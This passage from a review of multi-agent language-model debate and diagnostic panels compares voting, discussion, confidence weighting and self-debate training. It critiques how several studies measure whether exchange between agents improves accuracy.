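A large gap suggests that the edited finding matters. The second probability is for the model's top diagnosis after the edit, so the gap would be zero if the model switched to another disease with equal confidence. The system therefore also uses the difference between the two diagnoses to choose which edits to show the specialists. The specialists discuss the case until at least 75% of them agree. If they reach the limit on rounds first, a judge agent picks one of the three candidates.

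Specialists played by DeepSeek-R1 changed their diagnosis 7.3% of the time on MIMIC, a set of hospital cases with four common abdominal diseases. They did so 8.1% of the time on MedCaseReasoning, a set of published case reports, and 22.0% on the emergency cases of ER-Reason. Specialists played by Llama 3.1 8B changed their diagnoses more often on all three datasets.

You et al. report that Llama's specialists changed more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They give correction rates of 32.3% on MIMIC, 12.5% on MedCaseReasoning and 12.0% on ER-Reason, apparently as shares of the changed diagnoses. If so, and if new errors were rarer than corrections on each dataset, at least three quarters of the changes on MedCaseReasoning and ER-Reason replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. DeepSeek's changes succeeded less often than Llama's on MIMIC and ER-Reason.

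In one of the corrections, a patient had fluid in his lungs after a brain haemorrhage, and the agent playing the lung specialist first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome. The neurosurgeon and another agent pointed to the brain injury and the order of events. The lung specialist then correctly attributed the fluid to that injury.

The whole system was more accurate than simpler methods. The table gives average accuracy over the three datasets for four of the seven models tested:

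| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 25.8% | 37.6% | 48.7% | 48.5% |
| Vote of three answers | 27.1% | 38.7% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Counterfactual panel | 39.0% | 40.2% | 55.2% | 62.1% |

The panel beat a vote among three answers by 1.5 to 11.9 points. But generating three answers takes far less computation than running a panel in which several specialists edit the case, re-evaluate it and then discuss it. The single answers also came from a plain prompt. With five example cases in its prompt, Llama reached 35.4% without a panel, within four points of the full system.

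The accounting rule gives a rough limit on how much the discussion contributed. On MedCaseReasoning, DeepSeek's panel scored 54.0% and a single step-by-step answer scored 44.7%, a difference of 9.3 points. The panel's specialists changed 8.1% of their diagnoses, so even if every change was a correction, the discussion could have raised their average accuracy by at most 8.1 points. At least some of the gain therefore probably came before the discussion. The specialists saw the results of the edits and the case summaries written for every specialist before giving their first diagnoses, so even those diagnoses are not independent round 0 answers.

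You and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using Llama and 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning. Removing the edited cases caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 43.3% to 23.3%, or from 13 correct diagnoses to seven. Removing the discussion also lowered accuracy, which is the study's most direct evidence that discussion helped. But the sample is small and seems unusual, since the same system scored only 22.7% on the 100 cases of the main test.

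### New facts and new opinions

A doctor may change a diagnosis because the patient mentions another symptom or because a colleague interprets the known symptoms differently. In an ordinary debate, only the second can happen, because all agents have the full question from the start. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, studied a system in which both are possible. A doctor agent questions a simulated patient, who answers only from a written case, for up to 20 turns. The researchers tested it on 4,421 cases and improved it step by step, using GPT-4o throughout:

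| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic doctor agent | 47.1% |
| Asks age and sex first and plans its remaining questions | 51.7% |
| From turn 10, also asks questions that separate the candidate diagnoses | 52.8% |
| Full system, with four further components | 57.4% |
| Diagnosis from the complete case, without an interview | 66.8% |

Better questions accounted for 5.7 points of the total 10.3-point gain, before the researchers added any of the four components. With the complete case, accuracy was 19.7 points higher than with the basic interview (last row), nearly twice the gain of the full system. The timing of questions also had a large effect. Accuracy was only 34.7% when the doctor agent began to focus on its candidate diagnoses at turn 2 instead of turn 10.

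The remaining 4.6 points came with the four components together. One summarises the conversation, one looks up diseases that match the symptoms, and one identifies missing evidence to ask about. Only the fourth resembles a panel. Ten agents, nine with different specialties and one general physician, each propose three diagnoses, and another agent selects from these. The ten don't discuss the case or revise their proposals after reading one another's.

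Adding this group by itself lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1%, but including it alongside the other components raised accuracy from 55.7% to 57.4%. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. The interview ends once a diagnosis reaches 95% confidence, and repeated proposals of the same disease raised the confidence before the doctor had asked enough questions. The group's ten members were all prompted versions of one model, so the system treated their agreement as stronger evidence than it was.

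The gains were smaller with other models, at 2.3 points for Grok-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 988 case reports from PubMed, a database of medical papers, both models scored more than five points lower with the full system than with the basic doctor agent.

### A panel whose specialists vote separately

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a case-adaptive panel that also works without discussion between specialists. An agent in the role of attending physician reads a hospital record, judges a list of possible diagnoses and recruits three specialists who suit the case. Each specialist separately votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or abstains if it lies outside their field. If those who vote agree and outnumber those who abstain, their decision stands. If too many abstain, the attending physician's first judgement applies. If the specialists disagree,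 the attending physician reads their reasons and decides.

The attending physician can overrule a majority. In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis because the patient had no fever or abscess. The third pointed to redness and swelling, and the attending physician correctly accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that fever and abscess would appear only later.

Unlike the ophthalmology study, this one includes a majority vote. The table shows scores on 2,000 records, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both accepting wrong diagnoses and missing correct ones (macro F1):

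| | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.7 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Majority vote | 85.8 | 74.0 | 78.2 |
| Case-adaptive panel | 87.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |

With Llama, the vote scored 7.2 points higher than a single agent, compared with 8.8 for the panel, and used about 6,300 tokens per record, compared with the panel's 15,500. With the other two models, the panel's lead over the vote was much larger, but the vote did worse than a single agent, which suggests that it was a poor baseline. The voters had identical prompts, and all calls used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, so the voters should have given nearly identical answers and the vote should barely have raised or lowered the score. The voting condition probably differed from the single agent in some other way.

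A better comparison would count the case-adaptive panel's own votes and leave out the attending physician, to show what the physician's decisions add to voting. It still couldn't measure whether specialists benefit from one another's opinions, because the specialists never see those opinions.

### What would show that the exchange helped

Bokov and colleagues designed their study to record opinions both before and after discussion. For each of 190 difficult published cases, a model wrote separate opinions in up to five clinical roles. The same roles then reviewed a shared report for up to five rounds, while a moderator revised it in response to their objections. The final reports scored higher than the main role's opinion on all five quality criteria that applied to both.

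In this comparison, the final report improved on one role's opinion, but it could draw on several opinions and many more model calls. A language model scored the texts for qualities such as factual grounding and coherence, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more correct diagnoses.

To credit the exchange with a gain in accuracy, a study would have to report the accuracy of the agents' independent answers, a vote over those same answers, a reflection control, and counts of beneficial and harmful revisions. None of the five studies reports all of these:

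| | Agents revise after reading peers | Accuracy of independent answers | Vote of the same models | Reflection control | Direction of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology councils | No, the chair writes the answer | Yes | No | No | From members' answers to the chair's |
| Counterfactual panel | Yes | No | Three answers only | No | Yes |
| Patient interviews | No | No | No | No | No |
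| Case-adaptive panel | No | Single agent only | Yes, with different prompts | No | No |
| Second opinions on published cases | Through a shared report | Quality scores for one role | No | No | No |

The largest gap in the ophthalmology study would take little work to fill, because the members' independent answers already exist and a judge has marked each one right or wrong. Someone would only need to group equivalent diagnoses and count the votes. The 100 vignettes might be too few to show whether the council is more accurate than the vote, though, since both would probably be right on more than 90 of them. If they differed on six vignettes and the council was right on five of those, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

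## Conditions under which revisions favour the right answer

Debate raises individual accuracy only when agents switch to the correct answer more often than they abandon it. An agent can switch to the correct answer only if it finds that answer itself or sees a peer propose it. The agent also needs a reason to prefer that answer to the wrong ones, such as its own knowledge, an argument it can check, or the greater confidence of peers who are right.

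### A correct answer among the peers

In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, about half of the agents that kept a wrong answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with the correct answer.

To measure how much correct peers help, the researchers took one agent that had kept a wrong answer on each of 250 questions and made up its peers' answers. The agent saw four answers without reasons, and only the mix of answers varied:

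| Answers shown to the agent | Agents correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Three peers for one wrong answer, one for another | 5.6% |
| Three peers for the same wrong answer, one correct | 14.0% |
| Two peers wrong, two correct | 61.2% |
| One peer wrong, three correct | 89.2% |

In both the first and second rows, three peers support the same wrong answer, so only the step between these rows isolates the effect of a correct answer being present. That step added 8.4 points, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 12.0. In the later steps, of 47 and 28 points, the correct answer also gained supporters and the wrong one lost them, so these steps combine the effect of an answer being correct with the effect of how many peers support it.

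The third row gives some evidence that correctness also affects which answer agents choose. No wrong answer had more supporters among the peers than the correct one. 61.2% of agents chose the correct answer, and at most 38.8% chose a wrong one, including their own. If only the number of supporters mattered, the correct answer should not have had such a large lead.

### Truth and numbers

In ordinary debates, correct agents tend to have more peers that share their answer. Among agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 52% of the correct ones had three peers that shared their answer, compared with 29% of the wrong ones that had at least one correct peer. Correct agents might therefore keep their answers more often simply because more peers agree with them.

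Hao and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing agents with the same number of supporters. The table shows what happened when agents saw only their peers' answers:

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Correct agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

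The level of support has a large effect, since both columns fall steeply as it grows. But in three of the four rows, wrong agents were more likely to adopt the correct answer than correct agents were to adopt a wrong one. When the researchers weighted both groups to have the same mix of support, the rates were 33.1% for beneficial changes and 24.4% for harmful ones.

The last row is the cleanest comparison, because each agent faced exactly one dissenting peer. A lone dissenter persuaded an agent three times as often when the dissenter was right as when it was wrong. Debate needs this asymmetry to do better than a majority vote. However, in the first row, a correct agent with no supporters gave up its answer 68.4% of the time, so many correct dissenters would abandon their position before they could persuade anyone in a later round.

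The way the two columns count changes may partly explain why the order is reversed in the first row. A correct agent counts as harmed if it adopts any wrong answer from a peer, while a wrong agent counts as corrected only if it adopts the correct answer. When four peers all disagree with a wrong agent, some of them may be wrong too. The same difference affects the second and third rows, where it probably makes the advantage of the correct answer look smaller than it is.

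The agents in the table showed this advantage without seeing any arguments. A model that usually answers a question correctly may sometimes give a wrong answer by chance, and seeing the correct option again could be enough to make it switch back. When agents also read their peers' reasoning, beneficial changes rose to 40.4% and harmful ones to 32.1%. Both increased by seven to eight percentage points, so reasoning made peers more influential without making agents better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

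Revision also helped less because some wrong agents had no correct peer. Of the wrong agents with at least one correct peer, 37.9% adopted the correct answer. Of all wrong agents, only 19.3% did, slightly less than the 20.1% of correct agents that adopted a wrong answer. The number of correct answers still rose slightly, but only because more agents were initially wrong than right.

### Telling agents to resist their peers

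One possible remedy for harmful changes is to encourage agents to be more independent. Hao and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available after round 0. They then gave the 20% of agents with the highest predicted risk a prompt that encouraged independence.

Within this group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial changes by 2.1, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.5 to a gain of 2.0. The prompt made agents less likely to change their answers but did not detectably improve accuracy.

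Given one agent that followed a peer and one that did not, the prediction ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. A version for predicting harmful changes specifically was right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The intervention worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to restrict it to agents that had started with a correct answer and kept that answer when reconsidering alone. Among the 20% of these agents with the highest risk, harmful changes fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6. An agent that is already right can safely ignore its peers, but in real use nobody knows which agents are right.

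### Whether a correct answer can prove itself

Research on human groups offers one explanation of when a correct minority can persuade the rest of the group. In 1986, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for what they called demonstrability. The group must share a system for judging answers, such as the rules of algebra, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the correct solution, and those who know it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

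The more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer correct members a group should need to reach it. One may be enough for a mathematical proof, while the majority usually decides a question of taste. For a panel of models, the ability to recognise a correct solution is the hardest condition to assume, because plausible wrong arguments also persuade models.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested panels on logic puzzles that are close to this ideal. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who can do either. The agents must work out everyone's role from what the characters say. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Finding a solution can be difficult, but an agent can check a proposed solution against each statement in turn.

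In most conditions, three agents first proposed roles for all the characters. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise that character's role after each discussion. A vote on each character decided the panel's final answer, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 broke ties. A puzzle counted as solved only if every role was correct.

| Characters in the puzzle | Agents' accuracy before debate | Agents' accuracy after debate | Panel accuracy before debate | Panel accuracy after debate |
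|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3% | 77.1% | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 27.1% | 55.6% | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These gains are far larger than those on general knowledge tests. The initial vote was less accurate than the average agent, which can happen when one strong agent solves puzzles that its two weaker partners get wrong. Voting then discards the correct solution, whereas discussion lets the strong agent demonstrate it.

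But the experiment had no reflection control. Working through a puzzle one character at a time also gives agents many more chances to reason, so they might have solved more puzzles that way even without peers. The tie-breaking model could also have raised panel accuracy, though it can't explain the rise in the agents' own accuracy.

### Strong agents and weak ones

Wu and colleagues also grouped agents by whether they were in the majority before each discussion. Agents in a correct majority still had the correct role afterwards more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. Agents in a wrong majority reached the correct role 34.4% of the time if they used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% if they used GPT-5 mini. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

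Even on puzzles with checkable solutions, the stronger models overcame a wrong majority only about a third of the time. The difference between the models fits the idea that an agent must be able to recognise a correct solution, but doesn't prove it, because a strong model may also solve the problem itself on a second attempt.

Wu and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound the agents' arguments were. Agents were right more than 90% of the time when they followed well-rated arguments, but most models were right less than 55% of the time when they did not. Part of this difference follows almost by definition, since a sound argument about a logic puzzle usually leads to the correct role.

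Weaker agents did not necessarily learn from a strong partner. In the eight-character puzzles, GPT-5 mini's teammates were right 80% of the time when it gave highly rated arguments, compared with 93% when GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, did so. Wu and colleagues conclude that weak models often can't judge the quality of what they read.

Another possible explanation is that the agents receiving GPT-4.1 mini's arguments were better at the puzzles. In the team designs used for this analysis, GPT-4.1 mini worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the study, while GPT-5 mini worked with two models that scored lower. A fairer test would give the same arguments to both strong and weak agents.

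Across the experiments, the agents' initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of final accuracy. Panels also did better when they began without a clear majority, which fits the finding that agents rarely overturn a wrong majority. Letting agents see one another's confidence scores had no clear effect.

### Confidence as a guide

Confidence scores can help only if confident agents are more often right and their peers give them more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* builds both conditions into the counting model. Instead of adding one for every answer, an agent adds the confidence that came with it, a number between 0 and 1:

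new belief = (weight on correct answer + confidence in correct answers) / (total weight + total confidence)

The paper's theorem assumes that the agents are identical and read one another's answers. It also assumes that, on average, correct answers receive at least as large a share of the total confidence as their share of the answers. Under these assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer rises or stays the same on average. This makes the belief a submartingale, whereas in the original counting model it is a martingale.

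Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads one answer from a peer that is also right 60% of the time. If the peer's confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, the agent's expected belief rises to

0.6 × 3.9/5.9 + 0.4 × 3/5.5 = 0.615

If the peer were equally confident in both cases, the expected belief would stay at 0.6. If its confidence were 0.5 when right and 0.9 when wrong, the expected belief would fall to 0.585. Sharing confidence can therefore make agents less accurate if they are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

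The proof has a gap, because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. In a counterexample, an agent starts with a weight of 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on the wrong one. When its peer is right, the peer's confidence is 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half, averaging 0.505. When the peer is wrong, its confidence is always 0.48. Correct answers receive more than their share of the confidence, as the theorem requires, but the agent's expected belief in the right answer falls from 0.6 to 0.583.

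This happens because highly confident answers also increase the total weight, so each additional unit of confidence has less effect. The problem is small when the agent's existing weights are large, and it disappears if all correct answers have one confidence level and all wrong answers have a lower one. The basic idea still holds, but positive correlation alone is not quite enough. The theorem is also about individual beliefs, so it doesn't establish that the panel will be more accurate than its initial vote.

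### Training agents to express and use confidence

Ordinary models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. On a set of hard questions, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, the latter not much better than chance. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that training both models with a reward for being confident when right and unsure when wrong raised these figures to 76% and 75%.

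The researchers then trained the models to take their peers' confidence into account when revising their answers. The models learned to skip the discussion and print only an answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". Because these phrases were rewarded, their use in the debates is not evidence that the models considered one another's arguments.

The study also tested a way of getting more correct answers into the debate. Instead of starting with five random answers, it generated ten and selected five that included as many different answers as possible. The table shows simple averages over six tests, calculated from the paper's results:

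| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, trained to revise without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained to use confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers, trained to use confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Debate initially lost to the vote, but with both changes it won by about two points. The fourth and sixth rows give the best estimate of the effect of confidence, since both involve varied answers and training to revise. Confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and just under one for Llama.

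The evidence that debate outperforms voting is weaker. Five agents debating over five rounds produce 25 responses, plus five more for the varied start, while the vote uses five. Training the models to express confidence also raised the accuracy of their individual answers by about one point on the hard questions. A vote among many answers from the trained model would separate these advantages from the effect of the debate, but the paper doesn't report one.

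### What varied answers contribute

Selecting different starting answers raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Debate accuracy rose by much less than the number of correct starting answers might suggest. One possible reason is that a single correct peer among four usually failed to change an agent's answer in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

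Selection also discards useful information about how common each answer is. Suppose eight of ten candidates are correct and the other two give different wrong answers. Five random candidates would include four correct ones on average. Five candidates selected to include every distinct answer would include at most three correct ones, so wrong answers would start the debate with a larger share of the candidates than they had among the original ten.

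On the full MMLU test, debate that started from varied answers, without confidence training, scored about two points below the initial vote for both models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* gives a theorem in favour of varied starting answers, but the theorem assumes that panels starting with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed. The MMLU result shows why this assumption may not hold.

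The paper also reports a weak correlation between the variety of the initial answers and the gain from debate. The coefficients were 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety explained less than half a percent of the differences in gain. The correlation is statistically significant, but with more than 26,000 observations even a tiny correlation is. Variety tends to be higher on difficult questions, where there are also more errors to correct. That alone could produce a correlation of this size.

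### Rules that protect correct answers

Choi and colleagues changed the debate procedure to try to preserve correct answers. In the most successful version, a script checked every response against the answer key and froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, while agents with wrong answers kept revising. After five rounds, this raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B panels from about 71% to 82.9%, six points above their initial vote.

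The researchers present this as an upper limit, since anyone who has the answer key doesn't need a debate. It is also weak evidence that debate can raise accuracy this much. If a script preserves each agent's first correct answer, more rounds raise accuracy even if agents learn nothing from their peers. Under this rule, an agent that chose between two options by flipping a coin would be right 50% of the time after one attempt, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

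The two rules that favour the majority's answer need no answer key, but on average neither made debate as accurate as the initial vote. The majority's answer is a good substitute for the key when most agents are right, but when most are wrong, the rules make their mistake harder to correct.

### Training on disagreements

Researchers can use known answers during training and then run debates without them. Ye and colleagues trained their pruner this way to choose which messages to pass on. *Learning from Self-Debate* instead trains the agents themselves to make better revisions.

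The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The training program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, puts them in random order, and has the model write a new solution after reading both. The reward is +1 if the new solution's final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Because the program also rewards the initial solutions, the model learns to solve problems alone as well as to revise.

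The comparison model had similar training on the same problems, but without the simulated disagreements. In each test, five copies answered, read one another's solutions and revised once. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems:

| | Initial vote | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate training | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
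| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate training | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate training | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

Self-debate training improved both the initial vote and the gain from debate. The improvement does not seem to come only from extra training. A version of Qwen3-4B whose training was stopped early, after less computation than the comparison model used, still reached 55.8% after debate. After self-debate training, Qwen3-4B also made more beneficial revisions on all four tests and fewer harmful ones on three, which is the change the method was meant to produce.

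The averages give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. For Qwen3-8B, debate added only 0.2 points on the largest test, which has 500 problems. It added 4.6 to 8.0 points on the other three, which are harder but have at most 40 problems each. Repeating each test five times reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

The benefit also shrank outside mathematics. The researchers tested the models trained on mathematics with common-sense questions, medical questions, and tasks that required picking a plausible continuation of a text or the more helpful response. Debate lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points after ordinary training and raised it by 0.2 points after self-debate training. The models may need training on each kind of question, or correct answers may be harder to recognise when no calculation can confirm them.

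Even in mathematics, the trained model did better with a large vote than with debate. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0% with a vote of 32 answers on the three smaller tests and four answers on the largest, compared with 61.6% for debate. The debate used ten responses per problem, so the vote had a considerable advantage on the three smaller tests. The paper doesn't include a vote of ten answers from the same trained model, which would be a fairer comparison.
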